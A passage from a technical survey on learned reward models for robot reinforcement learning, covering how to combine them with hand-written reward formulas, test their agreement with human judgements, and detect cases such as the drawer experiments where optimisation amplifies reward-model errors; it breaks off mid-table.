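Once the model exists, the engineer can use its score as the whole reward. OpenAI's 2017 backflip training worked this way, as did the real-robot training with RoboReward. This makes sense when nobody has a useful formula. But the model must then get everything right, including things the formula already handled, such as joint limits.

Adding the model to the formula keeps those terms. In an early example with robot hands, *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), Zihan Ding and colleagues trained one reward model on people's preferences between videos of simulated hands. They then used it to fine-tune policies for two-handed tasks to make the movement more human-like.

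Nayak and colleagues give a more recent example, in which a simulated vehicle drives to a goal around obstacles:

total reward = formula + 0.2 × model

They collected 350 comparisons. For each one, the annotator also ticked reasons for the choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the network learned to predict the reasons as well as the choice. They then trained one policy on the formula and another on the sum, and tested both on four new obstacle layouts:

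| Reward | Success | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 67.5% ± 4.2 | 11.02 ± 0.96 |
| Formula + 0.2 × model | 77.5% ± 5.7 | 10.92 ± 0.19 |

The success rate rose by 10 points, while the paths became only 1 per cent shorter on average.

Whether adding a reward model helped depended on how the team trained it. When the network learned from the choices alone, the policy at weight 0.2 succeeded 65 per cent of the time, no better than with the formula alone. Penalising large scores and sudden jumps between steps raised this to 82 per cent without the reasons and 73 per cent with them. At weight 0.1, using both the penalties and the reasons did best, at 78 per cent. The experiment is too small to settle whether the reasons help.

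The effect of a weight of 0.2 depends on the formula. If a model that outputs between 0 and 1 at each step is added with this weight to the walking formula, where a perfect step earns 5 points, it can add at most 0.2 points per step. This is about 27 times the largest foot-slide penalty, so the model could easily correct the slide. It also equals the reward lost when the torso is 21 centimetres from its target. If the model wrongly scores an odd posture highly, the policy can let the torso drift that far to get the bonus without a net loss of reward. The weight limits the model's contribution only if the model's output is capped.

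### Correcting the formula

A reward model that is added to the hand-written formula learns people's preferences without reference to that formula, so the sum may count some things twice. For example, viewers may prefer a robot to stay well clear of obstacles when the formula already rewards that. A model trained as a correction avoids double counting because it learns only what the formula gets wrong.

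Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair. The reward at each step is

corrected reward = formula + g

where g is a network. Training adjusts g so that the sum, rather than g alone, predicts people's choices. The quantity it minimises has three parts:

loss = L + λ₁ · mean[g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(preferred)²]

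L is the usual Bradley-Terry error for the corrected reward, and g(A) is the total correction over rollout A. The first mean penalises corrections on pairs that the formula already orders as people did. The second covers the remaining pairs and penalises any correction to the reward of the rollout that people preferred. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties, which decreases as judgements accumulate.

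For example, suppose the formula gives a sliding walk 4.0 and a clean walk 3.8, but a viewer prefers the clean one. Lowering the sliding walk's score by 1.3 puts the clean walk 1.1 points ahead, which gives a predicted 75 per cent chance that the viewer prefers it and an error L of 0.29. Raising the clean walk's score by 1.3 gives the same prediction, but with λ₂ at 1 it adds a penalty of 1.69. Training therefore lowers the sliding walk's score. This suits formulas that reward bad behaviour too highly, which the paper argues is how most reward hacking arises.

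Each pair to be judged contains one rollout from the policy trained on the current reward and one from a reference policy, which can be mediocre. If the current policy has found a way to exploit the formula, the comparison is likely to expose it. The engineer then updates g, trains a new policy and repeats the process.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on four simulated problems, none of which involves a physical robot. A program made the judgements from the true reward, with some random error:

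| Problem | Judgements per update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a small grid | 361 | 722 |
| Merging traffic on a motorway | 361 | 722 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two updates, the repaired formula produced better policies than a reward learned from scratch on three of the four problems and equally good ones on the traffic problem. By the end of the experiments, it had matched or beaten learning from scratch on all four. It still required a large number of comparisons for human judges to make. At the pace of the 2017 backflip comparisons, roughly 900 an hour, judging enough comparisons for a single update on the pandemic problem would take about seven hours, and full rollouts take longer to watch than those short clips.

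The tomato problem shows why starting from a formula can help. The agent should water every tomato, and only the first visit to each one counts. After 1,800 judgements, the reward learned from scratch still rewarded every visit, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. The original formula instead gave too much reward for a sprinkler square that made all the tomatoes look watered. Repairing it meant lowering that reward and leaving the rest mostly unchanged.

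A correction can use a different loss. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested a simpler method by Cao and colleagues (2025), which learns an added term with the ordinary Bradley-Terry error and had worked well on robot-arm tasks. It did badly on the tomato problem, where the agent kept heading for the sprinkler and the judgements concerned only what it did on the way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the robot-arm formulas, in contrast, already led to real progress. A walking formula that produces a decent walk with a stiff arm swing is closer to the robot-arm case, so the simpler method might be enough.

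The three ways of using a model compare as follows:

| | Replace the formula | Add with a weight | Correct the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 700 comparisons per task in the 2017 experiments; no new ones with a general model | 350 in the navigation study | 361 to 6,241 per update, all simulated |
| Inspection | Hard, unless the model scores named qualities separately | Formula and model can be plotted separately | The correction shows where the formula was wrong |
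| Effect of a wrong model | It can misdirect the whole task | The weight limits the damage if the output has a cap | It can cancel terms that were right, unless it has a cap |

A correction can make a policy worse even when it starts from a sensible formula. In the insulin problem, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. Cao and colleagues' method uses a function to keep the correction between −1 and 1 at each step, which at least bounds the error.

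Replacing the formula for the humanoid with the stiff arm swing would discard terms that already keep it upright and within its joint limits. A more sensible first attempt is to add a small, capped term trained only on judgements of the arm swing. The engineer can plot this term beside the formula's terms and remove it if the walk gets worse. The backflip formula ignored landing, so replacing it would discard less that is worth keeping.

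## Testing whether the model captures human judgement

A reward model that fits its training judgements well may still fail on new ones, so the engineer tests it on pairs that played no part in training. The agreement rate on those pairs means little by itself. Ninety per cent is poor if people agree with each other 99 per cent of the time, and it is no reason to use a network if adjusting a few weights in the old formula would do as well. Five tests, in this order, make the number easier to interpret:

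1. Measure agreement on pairs from motions or tasks that the model has not seen.
2. Measure how often people agree with each other on the same pairs.
3. Count how many of the formula's mistakes the model corrects and how many new ones it makes.
4. Break the results down by type of task.
5. Repeat the test with people who supplied none of the training judgements.

### Unseen motions in HumanTracker

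Liu and colleagues built HumanTracker from about 153 hours of motion capture. They sorted the motions into four families: daily activities such as walking, highly dynamic motions such as jumps, interactions with objects, and ground-level motions such as kneeling and rolling. Four existing policies then copied the motions on the same simulated humanoid. The team cut the rollouts into five-second clips and paired clips of two policies copying the same stretch of motion. Each of the six possible combinations of two policies supplied the same number of clip pairs.

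Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics judged 6,000 pairs of clips, one person per pair. They first decided whether either robot had lost its balance or failed to complete the motion. If neither had, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of locomotion and whole-body naturalness, in that order. They could also mark two clips as similar or impossible to compare. Liu and colleagues then mirrored every pair left to right, which produced the 12,000 pairs reported in the paper's summary, but they tested only on unmirrored pairs.

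The order of the criteria affects what a model can learn from the answers. A stiff arm swing falls under naturalness, the last criterion, so it would usually decide an answer only when two clips were about equal on everything else. A model trained on these judgements might detect foot sliding well but be of little use for the arm-swing problem.

HumanScore, the reward model that Liu and colleagues fitted to the answers, takes simulator logs as input instead of video. Each frame supplies 539 numbers. Of these, 70 describe the motion to copy and 469 describe what the simulated robot did, including 20 for the contacts, forces, velocities and accelerations of its feet. A Transformer, a network that can relate any frame to any other, turns the clip into a single reward r. Pairs with a clear preference contribute the usual Bradley-Terry error. For pairs that the judges marked as similar, the error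 is

−½ log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − ½ log σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

Neighbouring clips from one recording look much alike, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training pairs into the test. Liu and colleagues instead kept all clips from one source motion on the same side of an 80/20 split. They compared HumanScore with six metrics, each of which predicts that people prefer the clip with the smaller error, the better foot contacts or the smoother motion:

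| Score | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanScore | 90.8% | 87.4–93.8 |
| Error in the positions of body parts | 84.1% | 79.7–88.0 |
| Error in joint velocities | 84.0% | 79.8–87.9 |
| Error in joint angles | 80.5% | 76.0–84.8 |
| Accuracy of foot contacts | 78.8% | 73.7–83.6 |
| Joint jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 72.3% | 67.5–76.9 |
| Joint acceleration | 69.3% | 64.2–74.1 |

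HumanScore orders 9.2 per cent of pairs differently from people, compared with 15.9 per cent for the best single metric, a reduction of about 42 per cent. The two intervals overlap slightly, but both scores ordered the same pairs, so an interval for the difference between them would be more informative, and the paper does not give one.

The average also depends heavily on a few pairs. Liu and colleagues weight the four families of motion equally, so ground-level motions count for a quarter of the result. These motions make up 3 per cent of the recorded hours. If the test pairs follow the same proportions, at most about 36 of some 1,200 pairs are ground-level.

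The test motions are new to the model, but the same four policies produced the training and test clips. These policies differ greatly in quality. On daily motions, two of them completed 17 and 60 per cent of the recordings, while the other two each completed about 94 per cent. A model that learned to recognise the weaker policies' style could order many pairs correctly without judging the clips themselves. Using every pairing equally often does not rule this out. An engineer can check for it by reporting agreement separately for the two most similar policies, or by leaving one policy's clips out of training.

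There is some evidence that HumanScore uses what happens in the clip. Agreement rose steadily as the model received more of each clip, from one second to five. Removing the measured foot contacts reduced agreement most on ground-level motions, where contacts are complicated.

HumanTracker covers one robot in one simulator, and HumanScore needs exact contact forces that a real robot may be unable to measure. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on HumanScore and warn that doing so could produce behaviour that exploits its errors. Their results therefore support using it only for evaluation.

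### How often people agree with each other

Disagreement between viewers limits any model's agreement rate. Suppose a share p of viewers prefers clip A to clip B. A model does best by giving the majority's answer, which matches a randomly chosen viewer with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two randomly chosen viewers match each other with probability p² + (1 − p)². If three in four prefer A, the best model matches a viewer 75 per cent of the time, but two viewers match each other only 62.5 per cent of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Its highest possible agreement rate with individual judgements is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over the test pairs.

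In the invented example with 200 pairs of walks, three viewers were unanimous on 176 pairs and split two to one on 24. Two viewers agree on 92 per cent of pairs on average, since (176 + 24/3)/200 = 0.92. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match an individual viewer on 96 per cent of pairs on average, since (176 + 24 × 2/3)/200 = 0.96. The second figure slightly overestimates the match with viewers in general, because each viewer's own vote helped to decide the majority.

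*R^3* (2026), a paper on training robots to reason in words, makes this kind of comparison for written answers. Three people and three vision-language models graded 100 answers. On average, each person matched the human majority on 94.7 answers, and the models matched it on 90 to 93. The best model was therefore less than 2 points below the average person, although it was 7 points short of full agreement with the majority.

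HumanTracker has only one judgement per pair, so the highest agreement with human judgements that a model could reach on it is unknown. HumanScore has almost reached that limit if it is 92 per cent, but if it is 98 per cent, the model still misses a good deal that people agree on.

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges agreed with one another, though on animated human figures rather than robots. For each question, a judge watched four short clips from a motion-generating program and picked the most natural one, which gave three preference pairs, each with the chosen clip ahead of one of the others. On the 312 questions that all ten judges answered, they were unanimous 82 per cent of the time, and pairs of judges gave the same answer about 90 per cent of the time.

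If two judges pick the same clip, they agree on all three pairs. If they pick different clips, they disagree about those two clips, but their answers do not show whether they would agree on the other two pairs. Agreement on pairs therefore lies somewhere between 90 and 97 per cent. MotionCritic, the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on such choices, ordered 85.1 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, so it matches human choices less often than people match each other's. Many of its mistakes were near-ties, with its scores for the two clips differing by less than 0.73 in 35 per cent of its wrong answers but only 9 per cent of its right ones.

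The ceiling set by human agreement also depends on what the raters are judging. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated the same robot videos. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on task completion but only 0.54 on natural movement. On one set of humanoid tasks, though, the robots flailed so badly that 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero, leaving little room for disagreement.

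When a test set is full of obvious failures, people mostly agree on which walk is better, and the model probably agrees with them. That is weak evidence that they would agree on two competent walks that differ in their arm swing. The engineer should therefore have several people judge at least a sample of these close pairs, and report how often they agree with one another beside how often the model agrees with them.

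### The formula refitted to the same judgements

Liu and colleagues compared HumanScore with one metric at a time, which is an easy test to pass. A reward formula combines several terms, and nobody would expect joint-angle error alone to detect a sliding foot. HumanScore also had thousands of judgements to learn from, while the metrics had none. A fairer rival keeps the formula's terms and fits their weights to the same training pairs:

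P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + w₂[f₂(A) − f₂(B)] + …)

Here f₁(A) is the total of the first term over rollout A, and w₁ is its weight. Fitting a dozen weights takes seconds. If the fitted formula agrees with people about as often as the reward model does, the judgements were useful but the network was unnecessary, so the engineer can keep the formula.

The appendix to HumanTracker contains no comparison with combined metrics. Liu and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, for both linear and nonlinear combinations. The 42 per cent reduction was achieved with human judgements and a network together, so it is unclear how much of it a refitted formula would have achieved.

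Wang and colleagues did try combining metrics. The best of the 13 existing metrics they tested, which measures contact between the figure and the ground, ordered 71.8 per cent of pairs correctly. They then trained a standard classifier on MotionCritic's score and four simpler metrics, including the one for ground contact:

| Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| MotionCritic alone, full test set | 85.1% |
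| Ground contact alone, full test set | 71.8% |
| Classifier with MotionCritic and four metrics | 82.5% |
| Classifier with the four metrics only | 66.5% |

The refitted formula's 66.5 per cent is probably lower than a carefully refitted one could reach, so the 16 points that MotionCritic adds in the last two rows may be an overestimate. A well-fitted combination should do at least about as well as its best ingredient, but this one did 5 points worse than ground contact alone. The classifier also did worse with MotionCritic included than MotionCritic did by itself. Wang and colleagues fitted the classifier on part of the 5,823-pair test set, whereas MotionCritic was trained on 46,740 pairs. They have better evidence that the metrics add almost nothing to MotionCritic. A small network given all five scores reached 85.2 per cent, against 85.0 for MotionCritic alone on the same pairs.

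In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison using a driving simulator. They showed each of 15 people 100 pairs of drives and used each person's preferences to fit personal weights for a formula with four terms: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding the other car. They then added a fifth term, computed by a small network trained on 70 of the person's preferences, and used the other 30 to select the best networks. They tested the formula with and without the fifth term on 75 new pairs.

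The learned term improved predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2 and 21 per cent. The improvement tended to be small for people whose choices the refitted formula already predicted well, and there was none for the person it predicted best. The test may have slightly favoured the formula, because Katz and colleagues produced every test drive by optimising a random weighting of the four hand-written terms, so the drives differed mainly in what those terms measure. Even so, the study shows why refitting should come first. For some people refitting was nearly enough, and a single learned term provided most of the remaining gain, since adding more brought no significant improvement.

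### Mistakes corrected and mistakes added

The model's overall rate of agreement with human judgements may not show whether it corrects the formula's errors. A network that only reproduced the formula's ordering would have the same agreement rate as the formula and correct nothing. Testing only the pairs that the formula got wrong is also misleading, because the formula scores zero on them by construction and a coin toss would score 50 per cent. The engineer needs to check the model on both these pairs and the pairs that the formula got right.

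Take the version of the walking example in which the arm swing caused most of the disagreements and edits to the formula reached at most 85 per cent. Suppose the engineer refits the formula, adds a small capped term for the arm swing and tests both versions on 400 fresh pairs that viewers judged unanimously. The counts here are invented:

| | With arm-swing term: right | With arm-swing term: wrong |
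|---|---|---|
| Refitted formula right | 330 | 10 |
| Refitted formula wrong | 38 | 22 |

Agreement rises from 340 pairs to 368, or from 85 to 92 per cent. The new term corrects 38 of the 60 mistakes and adds 10. Only these 48 pairs carry information about which version is better. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(38 + 10 − (38 − 10)²/400) / 400 = 0.017

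so the gain is 7 points, give or take about 3, or somewhat more if several pairs come from the same motion. Liu and colleagues allow for such pairs by resampling whole source motions instead of single pairs when they compute their intervals.

The engineer should also look at the 10 new mistakes one by one. If the new version ranks a stumbling robot above a steady one because its arms swing nicely, the weight on the arm-swing term is too high.

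### Results by type of task

This breakdown matters most for general reward models, because engineers use them on tasks that the developers never tested. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) checks three of them against RoboArena, the set of real-robot trials whose ratings are also part of RoboReward's training data. In RoboArena, an evaluator writes an instruction, runs several policies from similar starting positions without knowing which is which, and scores every rollout. Across 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each, the paper measures how often each model ranks two rollouts of the same task in the same order as the evaluator's scores.

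The three models get a reward from video in different ways. ReWind learns from successful demonstrations and from altered copies of them that stand in for failures. GVL prompts a vision-language model, here GPT-5, to rate the frames of a video in shuffled order. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on labels of task progress.

The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects. Their accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring. It was 52 to 62 per cent on tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 47 tool-use tasks and no margins of error in the paper, the differences between the models on these tasks may be chance. The drop from pick-and-place to tool use is more convincing because it appears in all three models.

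Two videos show the models rewarding robots that made mistakes. Tian and colleagues recorded one of them on their own hardware. In it, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In the other video, a robot pouring nuts from a cup onto a plate spilled some outside it, while the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising. Both robots seemed to be making progress, and the models had mostly learned to score progress. Tian and colleagues doubt that missing touch or force sensors explain the errors, because people can judge such rollouts without them.

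They ranked rollouts by adding up the rewards of all frames, which may exaggerate the problem. A failure near the end lowers the total only a little, even if the model's reward drops to zero at the right moment.

To find out whether examples of failure would help, they changed the prompt that GVL receives:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of typical failures | Little or none |
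| Descriptions and videos of failures | About 8% better on simple tasks such as picking and pushing; little change on tool use |
| Descriptions, videos and a reward for every frame | About 10% better on tool use and pouring |

The result for videos fits Lee and colleagues' finding in RoboReward that manufactured failures hardly helped the model judge genuine ones. The 10 per cent gain is harder to interpret. The failures had no frame-by-frame labels, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score each pair of test rollouts ten times and used a set of scores that matched the evaluator's preference as examples in the prompt. If an example came from the same pair that GVL then had to rank, the prompt strongly hinted at the answer.

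Other tests of general models also show modest agreement. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares reward models with human ratings on 1,000 examples and finds rank correlations of 0.38 for RoboReward when it scores single videos and 0.49 when it compares two. The paper's own model reaches 0.42 and 0.55. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), four general-purpose models picked the rollout with more progress in only 61 to 65 per cent of pairs. Models whose scores changed more when the researchers reworded the instruction ordered pairs less accurately. Rewording the instruction and scoring the same video again is therefore a check that needs no new human judgements.

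Accuracy also depends on how much of the rollout the model receives. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with a method that shows a vision-language model only the last frame of each video. Robometer, which compares whole sequences, was 27 per cent more accurate on pairs with different quality labels. The last frame can show where an object ended up, but not whether the arm hit something on the way.

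A specialised model can also be less accurate for some motions than others. MotionCritic ordered 94 per cent of pairs correctly for walking but only 78 per cent for eating. For sitting, the simple ground-contact metric was more accurate, at 90 per cent against MotionCritic's 86. An engineer who saw only the overall averages, 85 per cent for MotionCritic and 72 for the ground-contact metric, might have discarded the better metric for sitting.

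### New judges

A model trained on six people's answers may have learned their particular habits. Liu and colleagues balanced their split so that all six annotators appear in both the training and the test pairs, so HumanTracker cannot show how well HumanScore predicts anyone else's judgements. All six are also specialists who followed the same list of criteria. Someone who shares a kitchen with the robot might care less about jitter than about how close its elbows come to them.

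Wang and colleagues ran three tests of whether MotionCritic captures human judgement. In the first, they retrained it on data split by annotator, so that no annotator's answers appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell from 85.1 to 80.1 per cent. Part of the drop may be unrelated to the change of annotators, because the accuracy of the ground-contact metric, which is not trained on human answers, also fell on the new test pairs, from 71.8 to 68.1 per cent.

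The researchers also asked a new person to judge pairs of clips from a different motion generator, and the original MotionCritic agreed with that person on 81.4 per cent of them. They then sorted 1,190 recordings of real human motion into five groups by MotionCritic's score and asked five new volunteers to compare clips from different groups. The volunteers' preferences broadly followed the scores. At least for animated figures, most of what the model learned also applies to other people's judgements.

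How far this holds depends on whether a preference is a matter of taste. People seem to agree that a twisted limb looks wrong, but in the driving study Katz and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each person because they expected drivers to want different things. If new judges disagree with each other as well as with the model, more training data will not resolve the disagreement. If they agree with each other, the original panel was probably unrepresentative.

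### Correct answers from the wrong features

A model can pass all of these tests by relying on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave an early systematic demonstration on three simulated tasks. A program supplied 52,326 comparisons per task using the true reward, so neither a shortage of data nor human disagreement could explain the outcome. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

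| Task | Agreement on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot should reduce the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most training rollouts, the spoon approached from the front, where this distance equals d, which measures how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. A model that rewards a low d therefore orders those rollouts correctly. But d is negative behind the mouth, so the learned reward was higher for a spoon 10 centimetres past the mouth than for one at the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

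In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to accompany slightly better rollouts, and the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it. Removing joint angles and speeds from the model's inputs helped a lot. Removing inputs did not solve the feeding problem, where the model needed the input it had misused.

Missing inputs caused similar problems. In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues left the food's position out of the reward model's inputs. The policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the food's position was included.

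Random held-out pairs do not expose these faults, because they contain the same coincidences as the training pairs. The engineer has to construct pairs that separate the suspected feature from the quality people care about. For the feeding robot, one such pair would show the spoon at the mouth in one rollout and behind the head in the other.

The same method can show whether a model for the walking humanoid has learned to reward low torque instead of a good arm swing. The engineer can collect or edit rollouts so that natural swings have high torque and stiff ones have low torque, then ask viewers to judge them. If viewers prefer the natural swings but the model scores the stiff ones higher, torque is the likely cause. Removing torque from the model's inputs or adding such pairs to the training data may fix this. However, the check covers only the features the engineer thought to vary, and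 a policy in training can change many others.

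## Checking the reward before training a policy on it

A reward model that agrees with people about existing rollouts can still lead to a bad policy, because training favours behaviour that the model scores too highly. An engineer can examine a few hundred rollouts of the policy before training it on that reward and predict some of the failures that training will make more common.

### How training multiplies a rare error

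*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the policy trained on the model falls short of the best policy under the true reward. The reason is easiest to see when a formula gives the trained policy's behaviour.

Engineers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which is a cost for moving the policy's behaviour away from the initial policy. Write π₀(τ) for the probability that the initial policy produces rollout τ, and π(τ) for the same probability after training. Training then tries to maximise

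Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies behave identically, and β sets how much it costs. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another cannot improve the total, so r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] must have the same value for every rollout. Solving for π gives

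π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Training multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A small β means strong optimisation.

An invented example, adapted from a model in Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), *How to post-train on a surrogate*, shows the effect on a rare error. A humanoid's initial policy walks normally in 99 per cent of rollouts and shuffles in 1 per cent. People would score a normal walk 0 and a shuffle −1, but the reward model scores them 0 and 1.

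| | Initial policy | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of shuffles | 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Average score from the model | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| Average score from people | −0.01 | −0.60 | −0.996 |

With β at 0.2, the probability of a shuffle relative to a normal walk grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. A test on random pairs from the initial policy would barely reveal the model's error, because only 2 per cent of pairs contain one shuffle and one normal walk. If the model orders the other pairs as people do, its agreement rate is still 98 per cent.

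Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a bound that makes the missing condition explicit. With β as defined here, it is

regret ≤ (1/2β) × C × V

where the regret takes the KL penalty into account. V is the variance of the model's error on the test rollouts. C is the largest factor by which any rollout could become more common than it was in the test, whether the policy trains on the model, on the true reward or on a mixture of the two. In the example, V is 0.04 and C is 60, so the bound allows a regret of about 6. The actual regret is about 1. Low error is therefore reassuring only if the test rollouts already include a fair number of whatever the trained policy will do, or if β is large enough to keep the policy close to where it started.

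Real training may stop long before this optimum, in which case a rare error can stay harmless. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient training, the usual method, in which an output affects each update in proportion to its current probability. In a two-output version of their setting, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to double its share. They prove that errors on outputs below some probability barely change a training run of a given length. The proof covers a simple kind of policy, and this threshold shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. A one-in-a-million failure may therefore never matter, but it would be unwise to rely on a 1 per cent failure staying rare.

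### The drawer experiments

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* that a robot reward model can pass the usual checks, tests on held-out pairs and a rising success rate, while training teaches the robot to act on the wrong object. They trained policies on Robometer and RoboReward, the two general reward models described earlier, and used the simulator's record of each object to measure what the robot did.

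In the main task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 88 of 512 rollouts (17.2 per cent), opened the wrong drawer in 72 (14.1 per cent) and failed in some other way in 352, usually by making little progress.

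Each training run used 5,040 rollouts. Robometer scored a rollout at the end, from eight video frames, by estimating the probability that the robot had succeeded. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same policy in the same way on true task completion, which depends only on how far the middle drawer opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
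|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The published recipe gives a reward at every step and ends the episode once Robometer's estimate passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, that rule would have ended 89 per cent of the attempts on the wrong drawer but only 73 per cent of the successful ones.

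The result is unlikely to be due to chance. The team added three runs per reward to the first comparison, and all eight Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures, by 7.4 to 13.5 points. The eight runs trained on task completion changed these failures by −0.4 to 4.1 points. The policy, task and training method were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

An engineer watching only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17 to 27 per cent. Some of those successes were also flawed, because the robot opened the upper drawer as well. Over the eight Robometer runs, such rollouts accounted for about half the gain in success, compared with about a quarter in the task-completion runs.

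Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the true reward includes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers a reward that correlates with the true one on the initial policy's behaviour. Optimising that reward counts as hacking if the policy ends up with less true reward than it had at the start. If only success counts, the drawer policy improved, so the definition does not apply. If opening the wrong drawer subtracts as much reward as opening the right one adds, the two changes nearly cancel out (10.2 − 10.9 = −0.7), and the 5,040 training rollouts produced no net gain.

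### Trials on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a widely used robot arm, in front of a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. They did no further training on the hardware. They tested three Robometer policies and three task-completion policies 40 times each, alternating between them and the initial policy in random order:

| Policy | Trials | Success | Wrong drawer |
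|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the task-completion policies, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25. The team had chosen this comparison before the first trial. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 times for each task-completion policy. The differences in success are too small to interpret with this many trials.

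### An AUROC of 0.850

Robometer had looked accurate on the initial policy's rollouts, where Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The failures in those pairs are of two kinds, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

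AUROC = λ × (success vs wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × (success vs other failure)

The weight λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, here 72 out of 424, or 0.17. Robometer scored 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures, little better than a coin toss:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Wrong-drawer failures are a small part of the total, so they barely affect the overall figure. A model that scored all of them above every success would still reach 0.76. The problem was worse in a second drawer study, which started from a different policy. The AUROC over all rollouts in that study was 0.813, but it was only 0.372 for wrong-drawer failures against successes, which means Robometer ranked those failures above successes more often than not.

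Luo and colleagues investigated what Robometer had missed by keeping the videos and changing the instruction. Under "pick up the cup", the scores of successes fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the model can detect a completely different task. Under "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening should have scored low, but their scores rose to 0.75, above the 0.60 for videos of the upper drawer opening. RoboReward had the same problem. Both models confused neighbouring drawers even though their training data already included videos paired with wrong instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

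### Which outcomes become more common

Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes. About two-thirds of the initial rollouts were other failures, which averaged only about 0.18. Because successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above these, training may reinforce both rather than gradually remove the wrong-drawer failures.

The formula for the trained policy turns this into a rule. Adding up the probabilities of all rollouts with outcome c gives

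new share of c = old share of c × (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) overall)

When optimisation is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

old share × [1 + (mean reward of c − overall mean reward)/β]

so an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. In the drawer task the overall mean is 0.32, so the rule predicts that successes and wrong-drawer failures will both grow.

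Treating the reward as constant within each outcome gives a rough idea of the amounts. With β at 0.5:

| Outcome | Old share | Mean reward | exp(r/β) | Old share × exp(r/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
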